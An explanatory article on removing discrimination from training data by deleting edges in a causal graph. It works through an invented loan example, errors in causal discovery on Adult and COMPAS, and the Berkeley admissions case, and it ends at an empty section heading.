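# Debiasing training data by deleting edges from a causal graph

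## Paths from a protected attribute to an outcome, and what deleting one means

Causal debiasing is a family of methods for removing discrimination from a dataset before anyone trains a machine-learning model on it. The model learns from records of past decisions, such as a bank's old loan files. If loan officers marked down applicants of one race, a model that imitates them well will do the same. The methods start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. They trace the routes by which a protected attribute (a characteristic such as race or sex, on which nobody should base a decision) affects the outcome (the label the model will learn to predict, such as loan approval). Someone judges which routes are unfair. The method then deletes arrows until no unfair route remains, and produces a new dataset as if the deleted arrows had never existed.

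Deleting edges is appealing because it is selective. A lender that forced approval rates to be equal across groups would also remove differences that many people accept, such as those due to income. In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang, Wu and Wu criticize earlier methods because they could not separate the effects of discrimination from mere correlations with race or sex. A correct causal graph offers a way to separate them.

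### Graphs, equations and interventions

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a graph of four variables. Arrows run from race to postcode and income, and from each of those three variables to the loan decision. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. The loan example below uses this graph with invented numbers. Every variable takes the value 0 or 1.

| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Direct causes | Probability of the value 1 |
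|---|---|---|---|
| C, protected attribute | member of the advantaged group | none | 0.5 |
| Z, postcode | favoured postcode | C | 0.3 if C=0, 0.8 if C=1 |
| I, income | high income | C | 0.4 if C=0, 0.6 if C=1 |
| Y, outcome | approval | C, Z, I | 0.1 + 0.1C + 0.3Z + 0.4I |

Each row defines a structural equation, a rule that sets a variable from its direct causes (called its parents) and its own noise term. The noise represents everything outside the diagram that affects the variable. For approval, the noise can be treated as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the lender approves the loan if that number is below the probability in the last column. An applicant from group C=0 with an unfavoured postcode and a high income has an approval probability of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

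Running the rules in order, causes before effects, generates a population of applicants. It also gives the probability of any complete record as a product with one factor per variable:

P(C, Z, I, Y) = P(C) × P(Z | C) × P(I | C) × P(Y | C, Z, I)

This formula factorises the joint distribution into the probability of each variable given its parents. The record just described, with the loan approved, has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.07, so about 70 of every 1,000 applicants fit it. The formula assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. It would be wrong if, for example, unrecorded inherited wealth raised both income and the chance of a good postcode within each group. Where the assumption holds, an analyst can replace one factor without changing the others, and every method of edge deletion that works from an explicit graph relies on this.

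An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. The intervention written do(Z=1) gives everyone a favoured postcode, whatever their group, and leaves the other rules unchanged. The result can differ from the result among people who already live there. In the loan example, the lender approves 69% of applicants in favoured postcodes and 30% of the others, a difference of 0.39. Under do(Z=1) and do(Z=0), the rates are 65% and 35%, a difference of 0.30, which equals the weight of postcode in the approval rule. The other 0.09 arises because favoured postcodes have more members of group C=1, who have higher incomes on average and a direct advantage with the lender.

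### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

A causal path follows arrows from a cause to an effect. In the loan example, the direct path is the single arrow C→Y. It corresponds to direct discrimination, in which people are treated worse explicitly because of the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues interpret its effect as the change in approvals for the disadvantaged group if the bank were told to treat those applicants as members of the other group, with everything else in their files unchanged.

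An indirect path runs from the protected attribute to the outcome through a neutral variable, meaning one that is not itself protected. The loan example has two, C→Z→Y through postcode and C→I→Y through income. Whether an indirect path amounts to indirect discrimination depends on whether the lender can justify using the variable, which is a legal and moral question that the graph cannot settle. Zhang and colleagues treat postcode as unjustified and call it a redlining attribute, after the practice of refusing services to districts because of their location, which burdens the racial groups who live there. They treat income as a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, and later work calls such a variable admissible.

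Two variables can also move together without either affecting the other, because a third variable affects both. Such a non-causal path is usually called spurious. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) imagine a company that hires solely on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The hiring records show the largest possible gap between believers and non-believers, yet the effect of religion on hiring is zero by every standard causal measure, since changing an applicant's religion would not change the decision. The whole gap arises because education affects both religion and hiring.

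Deleting arrows that leave the protected attribute does not change this kind of gap, because the common cause is upstream of the attribute. Zhang and Bareinboim count the spurious path as a second form of indirect discrimination, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit the term to causal paths through unjustified variables.

The division into direct, indirect and spurious effects has become standard. Zhang and Bareinboim used the name "standard fairness model" for a graph with four groups of variables: the protected attribute, the outcome, the neutral variables between them, and the common causes behind them. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, built a general framework on this model. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, apply the same division to text. In their running example, an analyst asks a language model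 for stories about job applicants and wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary while keeping the effects that pass through education.

### The approval gap, path by path

The loan example deliberately leaves out common causes by giving C no parents. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption, reasoning that a protected attribute is usually an inherent characteristic of a person. Under this assumption, the difference in approval rates between the groups, known as the demographic-parity gap, equals the total causal effect of the protected attribute, so the entire gap arises through causal paths.

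Group C=0 has an approval rate of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.35. Group C=1 has a rate of 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.68. The gap of 0.33 divides as follows.

| Path | Weight in the approval rule | Difference between the groups | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C→Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C→Z→Y | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.15 |
| C→I→Y | 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.08 |

Someone who objects only to explicit use of race would remove 0.10 of the gap, while someone who also regards postcode as a redlining variable would remove 0.25 and leave the 0.08 that income explains.

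The contributions add up because the approval rule is a plain sum. Zhang and colleagues show that direct and indirect effects need not add up in general, though they do when every equation is linear. Suppose the lender gave a favoured postcode a weight of 0.3 for one group and 0.1 for the other. The contribution of postcode would then depend on which group's weight one used, so there would be no single way to divide the gap. Real decisions often involve interactions like this, which makes their gaps harder to divide than the one in the loan example.

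### Cutting an edge

Deleting an edge means regenerating the data so that a variable no longer responds directly to one of its causes. The cause stays in the dataset, and the other edges stay in the graph. This is narrower than intervening on the same variable. The intervention do(Y=1) would remove every edge into Y and approve everyone, whereas deleting C→Y removes only that edge, so postcode and income still affect approval.

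The approval rule still needs a number where C used to stand. A common solution is a surrogate value, a random draw from the overall distribution of the severed cause. In the loan example that is a coin flip, made afresh for each applicant and unrelated to the applicant's real group. On average it contributes 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the new rule is

P(Y=1) = 0.15 + 0.3Z + 0.4I

Approval rates become 0.40 for group C=0 and 0.63 for group C=1, so the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.23. The overall approval rate stays at 0.515. Treating everyone as a member of group C=0 would have narrowed the gap by the same amount but lowered the overall approval rate to 0.465, while treating everyone as a member of C=1 would have raised it to 0.565. The choice of surrogate therefore affects how many loans are approved in the new dataset, even where it doesn't affect the gap.

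People object to paths, but the method deletes edges, and one edge can belong to several paths. The three paths in the loan example share no edges, so the problem does not arise there. It does arise in the applicant stories of Okanović and colleagues, where sex affects education, employment and salary; education affects employment and salary; and employment affects salary. The analyst rejects the path from sex through employment to salary, but accepts the path from sex through education and then employment to salary. Both paths end with the edge from employment to salary. Deleting that edge would also break the accepted path, so the analyst has to delete the edge from sex to employment instead.

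### Why dropping the protected column is not enough

The obvious alternative is to remove the column for race or sex and train on the rest, which requires no graph. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and it is ordinary practice in American consumer lending, where the law forbids lenders to use such characteristics. Zhang and colleagues write that it eliminates direct discrimination but leaves indirect discrimination in place. The loan example suggests that part of the direct effect also survives.

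A model that learns approval rates from postcode and income alone is still affected by the 0.1 bonus that the lender's past decisions gave to group C=1. For each combination of postcode and income, the model learns the average approval rate, which includes the bonus in proportion to the share of applicants who belong to C=1.

| Postcode | Income | Share of applicants from C=1 | Prediction after dropping column C | Prediction after deleting C→Y |
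|---|---|---|---|---|
| favoured | high | 0.80 | 0.880 | 0.85 |
| favoured | low | 0.64 | 0.464 | 0.45 |
| unfavoured | high | 0.30 | 0.530 | 0.55 |
| unfavoured | low | 0.16 | 0.116 | 0.15 |

With the column dropped, predictions average about 0.644 for applicants with C=1 and 0.386 for those with C=0, a gap of about 0.258. If the analyst had deleted C→Y and regenerated the approvals before training, the gap would have been 0.23, which is the part that runs through postcode and income. The remaining 0.028 is direct discrimination that the model has learned to attach to postcode and income. It lowers the predictions for everyone with an unfavoured postcode, including applicants with C=1.

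Statisticians know this mechanism as omitted-variable bias. Žliobaitė (2015), in *omitted variable bias*, works it out for wages that depend on education x and, through prejudice, on race s:

wage = b₀ + b₁x + b₂s + noise

An analyst who leaves out race and fits a straight line to education alone does not recover b₁. The fitted coefficient tends to

b₁ + b₂ × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

where Cov is the covariance of education and race and Var the variance of education. More data will not remove the extra term. It vanishes only if race had no effect on wages to begin with (b₂ = 0) or if race and education are uncorrelated. Applied to postcode in the loan example, with income set aside, the ratio is about 0.5, so the weight on postcode rises from 0.30 to about 0.35. The full calculation with income included gives almost the same figure.

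Žliobaitė concludes that dropping the column is likely to amplify discrimination. Here, dropping it increases the penalty on an unfavoured postcode but shrinks the total gap from 0.33 to 0.258. The better remedy on that page is to fit the model with race included, then replace the race term with a constant. In the loan example, the constant would be 0.05, and the predictions would match the last column of the table. Deleting C→Y achieves the same result by changing the data.

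A lender could also drop postcode. A model that uses only income has a gap of 0.09, still slightly above the 0.08 that income accounts for, and it loses whatever postcode legitimately contributes to the prediction. Real datasets have many more columns to check. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists surnames and occupations, along with postcodes, as apparently neutral features that can carry the same information as the protected attribute, and notes that removing such features reduces predictive performance.

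One can measure how much the other columns reveal about a protected attribute. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) removed the borrower's age from a well-known set of Boston mortgage applications and used the remaining columns to predict whether the borrower was above or below the median age for the area. She then did the same for marital status. She scored the predictions by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status. The columns were mostly traditional lending variables, and Gillis expects lenders with richer data to recover more. The experiment shows that the information is available, but how far a lending model would use it depends, as in the formula above, on whether the protected attribute helps to predict the outcome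 once the other columns are in the model.

Excluding a protected attribute from a model does not always hurt the group one would expect. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform whose underwriting model excludes race and gender. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the auditors trained a model on the same variables. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers had received comparatively favourable terms. The audit concerns errors in predicting repayment and relies on race and gender inferred from borrowers' names, so it does not measure a path from race to a decision.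 But it is evidence against assuming that a model without these attributes is neutral between groups. Coots and colleagues found that including race and gender would have corrected the errors, but doing so would have broken fair-lending law.

### From a graph to a trained model

Edge deletion needs the protected column during the repair, since nobody can cut an arrow out of a variable they have not recorded. The work then proceeds in this order:

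1. Obtain a graph. Ghai and Mueller (2022), in *D-BIAS*, describe an interactive tool that infers a first draft from the data and lets a user add, remove or reverse arrows.
2. Judge its paths. The tool lists every causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome, and the user decides which are unfair. For the loan example, suppose the user objects only to C→Y.
3. Cut. The user picks the edges whose removal breaks the unfair paths and spares the others.
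4. Regenerate. A program recomputes each variable whose rule has changed, together with everything downstream of it. After the cut at C→Y only the approvals change, and each applicant keeps the same group, postcode and income.
5. Train. An analyst fits a model to the new dataset in the usual way.

Methods differ in how they carry out the middle steps. Zhang and colleagues first check whether the direct and indirect effects exceed a threshold, then adjust the outcome's probabilities just enough to bring those effects below it. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate neural network to generate each column from its parents. It cuts edges only when generating the new data, so the same trained system can produce datasets for different definitions of fairness.

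The model in the last step, called the downstream model, can be of any type. In *CausalPre*, Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025) count this as a main advantage of repairing the data, because the repair is done once and the people who later train on the file need no expertise in fairness.

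## Where the causal graph comes from and how it can be wrong

The loan example included a causal graph, but real loan records do not. A randomised experiment would be the most reliable way to find the graph, but nobody can assign applicants a race or a sex. Analysts instead draw the graph from what they know, estimate it from the records with a causal discovery algorithm, or combine the two.

Expert knowledge is most reliable about which variables come before others. Anyone can rule out an arrow from income to sex, but few people can say with confidence whether postcode affects approval once income is held fixed. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, 2026) drew a graph for 299 heart-failure patients using the medical literature and the help of one domain expert. Their graph contained loops, which a causal graph must not have.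 They also admit that arrows drawn after the data are collected may reflect correlations rather than causes.

### The PC algorithm on the loan example

Fairness researchers who estimate a graph have mostly used the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It tests whether the correlation between two variables disappears when a third is held fixed, as it does if the third variable is the only reason they are correlated, but normally does not if one affects the other directly. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps, which run as follows on a large file from the loan example.

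1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge. Four variables give six edges.
2. Test each pair for independence, and remove the edge if the test finds no clear correlation. All six pairs are correlated, so all six edges stay.
3. Repeat the tests with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then two. Within each racial group, postcode Z and income I are independent, so the edge Z–I goes. PC records that C separated them. The other five edges survive.
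4. Look for two unconnected variables with a shared neighbour that was not needed to separate them. Both arrows must then point at that neighbour, a pattern called a v-structure. Z and I share the neighbour Y, and separating them did not require fixing Y, so the arrows are Z→Y and I→Y.
5. Direct any other edge that has only one possible direction. An arrow Y→C would force Z→C and I→C as well, to avoid loops. That would be a v-structure at C, which step 4 excluded. The arrow must be C→Y.

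Two edges remain undirected, C–Z and C–I. Three graphs pass the same tests: race may affect both postcode and income, postcode may affect race, which affects income, or income may affect race, which affects postcode. Each can generate the same data. For example, the share of applicants who have C=1 and live in a favoured postcode is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if race affects postcode, and 0.55 × 0.727 = 0.40 if postcode affects race. Statisticians call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class.

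More records do not settle the direction of every edge. In the shorter published version of *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) simulated 100,000 records from a known graph with seven edges. PC and two other algorithms each found all seven but left three of them undirected.

PC also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects two of the recorded ones, and that effects do not cancel out exactly, an assumption called faithfulness. Suppose the lender favoured group C=0 by 0.23, just enough to offset the advantage that C=1 gets from postcode and income. Race and approval would be uncorrelated, and PC would delete the edge between them in step 2, even though the lender was openly using race.

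### What time order and fit scores add

Time order settles the two open edges in the loan example, because nobody's postcode or income affects their race. Analysts sort the variables into tiers and forbid arrows from a later tier to an earlier one, but this doesn't settle the edges within a tier. For the Adult dataset, 1994 US census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, Binkytė and colleagues put sex and age first, education and marital status second, and income, working hours and type of employer last.

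Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, measured how much sorting variables into tiers helps recover a causal graph. They sampled data from eight known graphs and tried to recover each one with and without three tiers (protected attributes, other variables and outcome). With the hill climbing search method, the tiers raised the share of true edges recovered from 58% to 73% and cut wrong edges from 38 to 19 per 100 true ones. The PC method gained less because it applied the tiers only after its tests. Its share of true edges recovered stayed at about 55%, while wrong edges fell from 33 to 22 per 100 true ones. Even with the tiers, hill climbing, the better method, missed about a quarter of the true edges. Their longer follow-up, *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* (2025), reports that the more accurate graphs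 also led to more accurate fairness assessments.

Language models are a newer source of background knowledge. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) uses one to draft the graph. The method selects which questions to ask the model because asking about every pair of variables becomes impractical in large graphs. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) continues this line of work. A language model is unlikely to produce an obviously wrong edge, such as one from marital status to sex, but real datasets don't come with a true graph for checking the less obvious edges.

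Hill climbing and a related algorithm, Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), look for the graph with the best fit score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = ln L − (k/2) × ln N

Here L is the probability that the best-fitting version of the graph assigns to the data, k is the number of probabilities or weights to estimate, and N is the number of records. A higher score is better in this form, though some software reverses the sign. The second term penalizes complexity. Without it, adding an edge would never lower the score.

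BIC's penalty can hide discrimination in a small dataset. In the loan example, the edge C→Y doubles the approval table from four probabilities to eight, which adds 2 × ln N to the penalty. The fit improves by only about 0.0055 per record. With fewer than roughly 2,500 applicants, BIC on average gives a better score to the graph without C→Y, even though race directly changes the chance of approval by ten percentage points. The German credit dataset, a standard benchmark in fairness research, has 1,000 records.

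BIC cannot distinguish postcode→race from race→postcode, because in data like these every graph in an equivalence class gets the same score. This limits what an analyst can learn from Ghai and Mueller's interactive tool, which displays the change in BIC after each correction to the graph. The displayed fit improved when they directed edges such as education→income, but the tool gives an undirected edge no weight, so directing it either way would probably have improved the score.

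### Documented errors on Adult and COMPAS

Ghai and Mueller ran PC on 3,000 randomly chosen records from Adult, without time tiers. PC left seven edges undirected and produced two arrows they judged to be backwards, from marital status to gender and from capital gain to education. They reversed both, reasoning that a cause must precede its effect and that sex is set at birth. If a user had deleted the arrow into gender instead, the tool would have generated new gender values for people in the data, because it regenerates whichever variable a deleted arrow points to.

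Ghai and Mueller's other example was COMPAS, a file of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. PC drew an arrow between age and race, and an undirected edge between gender and race. White defendants in the file were older on average than Black defendants, which Ghai and Mueller attribute to the file covering only people who entered the criminal justice system. If the police arrest young Black people at an especially high rate, age and race will be correlated among defendants even if they are unrelated in the county as a whole. The county's Black and white residents may also differ in age. Ghai and Mueller attribute the edge between gender and race to the surplus of men in the file, but that can't fully explain it, because a surplus of men creates a correlation only if it differs between the racial groups. They deleted both edges.

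Reversing these edges would not have helped, because neither variable in each pair causes the other. PC had detected real correlations, but it cannot represent a correlation that comes from how people were selected into the dataset.

### Different graphs, different amounts of discrimination

Binkytė and colleagues measured discrimination on both datasets using the graphs that several algorithms produced. Besides PC and GES, they used FCI, a variant of PC that allows for unrecorded common causes. Where an algorithm left edges undirected, they tried every permissible direction. In the table, a positive number means discrimination against non-white defendants or against women.

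| Dataset | Effect | Estimate under one graph | Estimate under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | total effect of race | 0.125 (PC, race→age and race→sex) | 0.050 (FCI, age→race and sex→race) |
| COMPAS | race, through age and sex only | 0.096 (PC, race→age) | −0.064 (PC, age→race) |
| Adult | total effect of sex | 0.196 (GES, sex→age) | 0.157 (GES, age→sex) |
| Adult | sex, through age and marital status only | 0.184 (PC, sex→age) | −0.003 (PC, age→sex) |

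The most striking result is in the second row, where reversing a single arrow turns discrimination against non-white defendants into discrimination in their favour. The two graphs belong to the same equivalence class, so they fit the data equally well. But an arrow between race and age is wrong in either direction, as is one between sex and age. Much of the spread in the table therefore comes from choosing between two false graphs, and an analyst who questioned whether the edge should exist would face less uncertainty than the table shows.

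Disagreement over the direct edge is harder to dismiss, since the direct path is the one that almost everyone considers unfair. On COMPAS, PC and FCI produced an arrow from race to reoffending, and GES did not. On Adult, results differ between studies even when they use PC. An earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), found a direct path from sex to income with a small effect of 0.025, compared with 0.175 through marital status. Binkytė and colleagues used seven columns of the same dataset and found no direct edge. Ghai and Mueller's corrected graph had four paths from gender to income, none of them direct. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues ran PC again in *Causal Humility* (2026) and found a direct edge. The runs differed in their columns, sample sizes and background knowledge, ordinary choices that few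 readers of a fairness report would question.

Zanna and colleagues also compared algorithms on a single set of columns. GES kept the direct edge from sex to income but found no path from race. FCI found a fully directed path to income only from marital status and left race, sex and age unresolved. They argue that when an algorithm finds no path from race, an auditor should report "no path identified under this specification" rather than that race has no effect, and should treat "unresolved" as a legitimate finding.

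The heart-failure study shows that graphs learned from data can differ greatly from an expert's. The most successful algorithm recovered 10 of the 27 connections in the expert graph. The direct effect of gender on death was −6.9% under the expert graph and +3.2% under the FCI graph, but this reversal means little because the standard deviation under the expert graph exceeded 39%. A more reliable result is that all but one of the variables that had carried an indirect effect of gender became common causes under the FCI graph, which moved their contributions from the indirect effect to the spurious effect. Someone deleting edges from the FCI graph would leave those contributions in the data.

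### What each error does to a deletion

Suppose an analyst of the loan file considers both the direct path and the path through postcode unacceptable. If the graph is correct, deleting C→Y and C→Z reduces the approval gap from 0.33 to 0.08, the part that income explains.

**A missing edge.** If the graph lacks C→Z, the list of paths omits the one through postcode, so the analyst severs only C→Y and the gap falls only to 0.23. If the graph lacks C→Y, someone who objects only to direct discrimination finds nothing to cut, and the whole gap of 0.33 remains. If an analyst with that second graph severs C→Z, the gap falls to about 0.08, whereas the same cut in the correct graph would have left 0.18. This is because the program regenerates approvals from a rule that no longer includes race, which removes most of the direct discrimination by accident, although the rule now gives postcode and income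 slightly too much weight.

If the graph reverses the edge between race and postcode, with Z→C in place of C→Z, postcode becomes a common cause of race and approval. The estimated causal effect of race falls from 0.33 to 0.18, and the remaining 0.15 is classed as spurious. The analyst deletes C→Y, sees no other unfair path, and again leaves a gap of 0.23. No independence test or fit score detects the error. Deleting Z→Y would block the postcode path whichever way the edge between race and postcode points, but would also discard any legitimate information in postcode.

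**An unmeasured common cause.** This error can make a fair lender look unfair. Change the example so that the lender ignores both race and postcode and looks at income and inherited wealth W, which the file does not record. Half of each group has wealth, and wealth also helps people move to favoured postcodes:

P(Z=1) = 0.1 + 0.5C + 0.4W

P(Y=1) = 0.1 + 0.3W + 0.4I

The groups have the same postcodes and incomes as before, and the approval gap of 0.08 arises entirely through income. But members of C=0 rarely live in a favoured postcode unless they are wealthy. Among residents of those postcodes, 83% of C=0 are wealthy, compared with 63% of C=1. The lender therefore approves C=0 more often at equal postcode and income, and an analyst who fits approvals to the recorded columns finds an arrow C→Y that looks like discrimination against C=1. Deleting that arrow and regenerating the approvals doubles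 the gap to 0.16, because the new rule raises approvals in the favoured postcodes, although the lender never used postcode, and no longer contains the false race term that had offset this effect.

Cohausz and colleagues describe the same pattern with students' motivation as the missing variable, and their software warns users when a protected attribute appears to have opposing effects. FCI would also detect this case, drawing a double-headed arrow between postcode and approval to mark a hidden common cause. But if postcode had even a small effect of its own on approval, the independence that reveals the hidden cause would disappear, and FCI would not draw that arrow.

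Ghai and Mueller produced an error of this kind in a simulated hiring dataset. They generated test scores and grades from scholastic aptitude and left aptitude out of the file, and the PC algorithm then drew an edge between test scores and grades. An auditor working with real data can't adjust for an unrecorded variable, but can examine how much it could matter. *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) uses the example of prison sentences, where the records may lack a defendant's housing situation, family background and birthplace. The paper derives bounds on several fairness measures, so that an auditor can check whether a conclusion would still hold if there were such hidden causes.

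### Which errors are harmless

An edge that points the wrong way does no harm as long as nobody deletes any edges. All three graphs that PC cannot rule out for the loan example can reproduce the original file exactly, so an analyst who only wants a synthetic copy can use any of them. An unnecessary edge also does little damage in a large file, since its estimated weight will be close to zero. Wrong directions matter when someone uses the arrows to decide which paths are unfair, because graphs that fit the data equally well can contain different paths.

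How much of the graph must be right depends on the aim. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) studies predictions that would stay the same if a person's protected attribute had been different. Making such predictions requires knowing which variables the attribute affects, but not by what route. The paper proves that if nothing in the graph affects the protected attribute, an analyst can meet this standard just as well as if the full graph were known. In its simulations, graphs learned by GES gave nearly the same fairness as the true equivalence class.

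Deleting selected paths takes more knowledge. Suppose postcode and income were also connected in the loan example. Every pair of variables would then share an edge, so PC would find no v-structure and could not direct any edges. Knowing that race comes first and approval last would settle every arrow except the one between postcode and income. If postcode affects income, perhaps through access to jobs, the program must regenerate incomes too when it deletes C→Z. If income affects postcode, through what people can afford in rent, incomes should stay as they are. The two graphs fit the data equally well but lead to different repaired datasets, and choosing between them requires outside knowledge about jobs and rents.

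## Deciding which paths are unfair

A correct causal graph shows the paths from race to a loan decision, but the analyst still has to decide which of them are unfair. To do this, the analyst sorts the neutral variables into redlining variables, whose influence on the outcome they reject, and admissible variables, whose influence they accept. In the loan example, with the direct path removed and income accepted, the gap is either 0.23 or 0.08, depending on how the analyst classifies postcode.

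People defend a variable as admissible on several grounds. It may be relevant to the purpose of the decision, as income is to repaying a loan. Zhang and Bareinboim use this ground when they let their hypothetical employer consider attributes critical to the success of the business. The applicant may have freely chosen the variable's value, or the difference between the groups may not result from earlier unfairness. These grounds can conflict. Income is relevant to repayment even where employers underpay one race, and postcode may predict default, perhaps through local unemployment, even where segregation explains who lives there.

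### The Berkeley admissions case

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. In the six largest departments, the figures were 44% and 30%. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed the records in 1975 and found no such pattern within departments.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
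|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 60% | 68% | 520 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. If each department had admitted women at the same rate as men, about 30% of the women would have got in, the same share as actually did.

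In the usual graph, sex affects admission both directly and through department choice. Edge deletion gives very different results depending on whether the path through department choice counts as unfair. The next table shows the results of the surrogate method from the loan example for the six departments.

| Edges deleted | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.7% | 30.3% |
| sex→admission | 46.8% | 30.3% |
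| sex→department | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Someone who considers the path through department choice fair deletes only the direct edge, and the admission gap grows from about 13 points to 16.5. It grows because department A had favoured women, so the deletion helps men, who were most of its applicants. Someone who considers that path unfair and deletes it, but keeps the direct edge, gets a dataset that favours women. These figures assume that no unrecorded variable affects both department choice and admission. Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal debated one possible variable of this kind, the applicant's state of residence.

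The argument for treating department as admissible is that applicants choose where to apply and departments differ in how many they can take. A committee that treats men and women alike cannot change where they applied. Bickel and his co-authors largely cleared the committees of bias and attributed women's lower overall admission rate to an upbringing and education that steered them toward crowded, poorly funded fields.

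But the choice of department may itself reflect how the university treated women. A department could have advertised in a way that put women off, or had a reputation for treating them badly. The university could also have given less money, and so fewer places, to fields that attracted women. A graph whose variables describe individual applicants cannot represent such a policy. Even equal admission rates within a department can hide bias. The data did not include qualifications, and women who applied to male-dominated departments may have been stronger candidates than the men.

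The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs, and Black applicants were less likely to have one. The graph has the same shape as Berkeley's, with race affecting the diploma and the diploma affecting the job. But the company could not show that the work called for a diploma, and the Court held the requirement unlawful.

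Applicants' choice of department is a good defence of Berkeley's admissions committees, but defending the university would need evidence about how it recruited students and funded departments. Deleting the sex→department edge would also produce records of people applying to departments they never applied to, which are of little use for training a model to rank a department's actual applicants.

### Rules for sorting the variables

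Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders proposed an early rule that needs no graph. The analyst names an explanatory variable E, and the rule counts this much of the gap as explained:

explained gap = Σₑ ½ [P(Y=1 | e, C=1) + P(Y=1 | e, C=0)] × [P(e | C=1) − P(e | C=0)]

The second bracket is the difference between the groups in how common each value of E is, and the first weights that difference by the average of the two groups' approval rates. The rest of the gap counts as discrimination. With income as E in the loan example, the explained part is 0.08 and the rest is 0.25, which matches the path-by-path calculation. At Berkeley, the gap is 13 points and department choice explains about 17, which leaves a difference of about 4 points in women's favour.

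Zhang and colleagues object that this approach does not correctly measure the explained part or separate direct from indirect discrimination. The approach works in the loan example because postcode and income are independent within each racial group. If a favoured postcode also raised people's incomes, the approach would count the whole income difference as explained, including the part caused by postcode.

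*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) defines two criteria for judging paths in a causal graph. Under the first, a sceptic rejects every causal path from the protected attribute unless it passes through a resolving variable, which the attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts. Under the second, a benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, a variable that the analyst thinks should not influence the prediction. Resolving variables are also called admissible variables, and proxies are also called redlining variables.

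*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a proxy as so closely correlated with the protected attribute that using it has almost the same effect as using the attribute itself. But correlation alone is a poor guide to whether a path is unfair. In the loan example, guessing an applicant's race from postcode is right 75% of the time, and guessing from income is right 60% of the time. The argument for accepting income is that it is relevant to repayment, and this argument would be just as strong if the two percentages were swapped.

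The formal test for proxy discrimination requires predictions to have the same distribution whatever value an intervention assigns to the proxy. The loan decisions fail this test for postcode because approval rates under do(Z=1) and do(Z=0) differ by 30 percentage points.

Researchers who repair databases use the sceptic's default, which treats every variable as inadmissible unless the analyst lists it as admissible. In a file with dozens of columns, the choice of default can matter more than the list. For example, if nobody considers length of employment, its influence is rejected under the sceptic's default but allowed under the benevolent one.

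The criteria also give different results for paths that pass through both an objectionable variable and an acceptable one. Suppose again that postcode affects income, which adds the path C→Z→I→Y to the loan example, and that the analyst objects to postcode but accepts income.

| Criterion | What the analyst lists | Path through an unlisted variable | Path C→Z→I→Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unresolved discrimination | resolving variables (income) | unfair | fair |
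| No proxy discrimination | proxies (postcode) | fair | unfair |
| Indirect discrimination as Zhang and colleagues define it | redlining variables (postcode) | fair | unfair |
| Database repair | admissible variables (income) | unfair | fair |

A lender could reasonably reply that a low income makes repayment harder whatever its cause. Someone else could reply that segregation should not affect lending decisions through its effect on income. Sorting variables cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about the path from segregation through income to the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path separately, but call this tedious in practice.

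Statistical tests cannot replace this judgement either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after the analyst has named the resolving variables, the joint distribution of the data is not in general enough to determine whether a predictor satisfies the sceptic's criterion. Two graphs can generate the same distribution even if every path runs through the resolving variable in one graph and some paths bypass it in the other.

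### Variables that mix merit and discrimination

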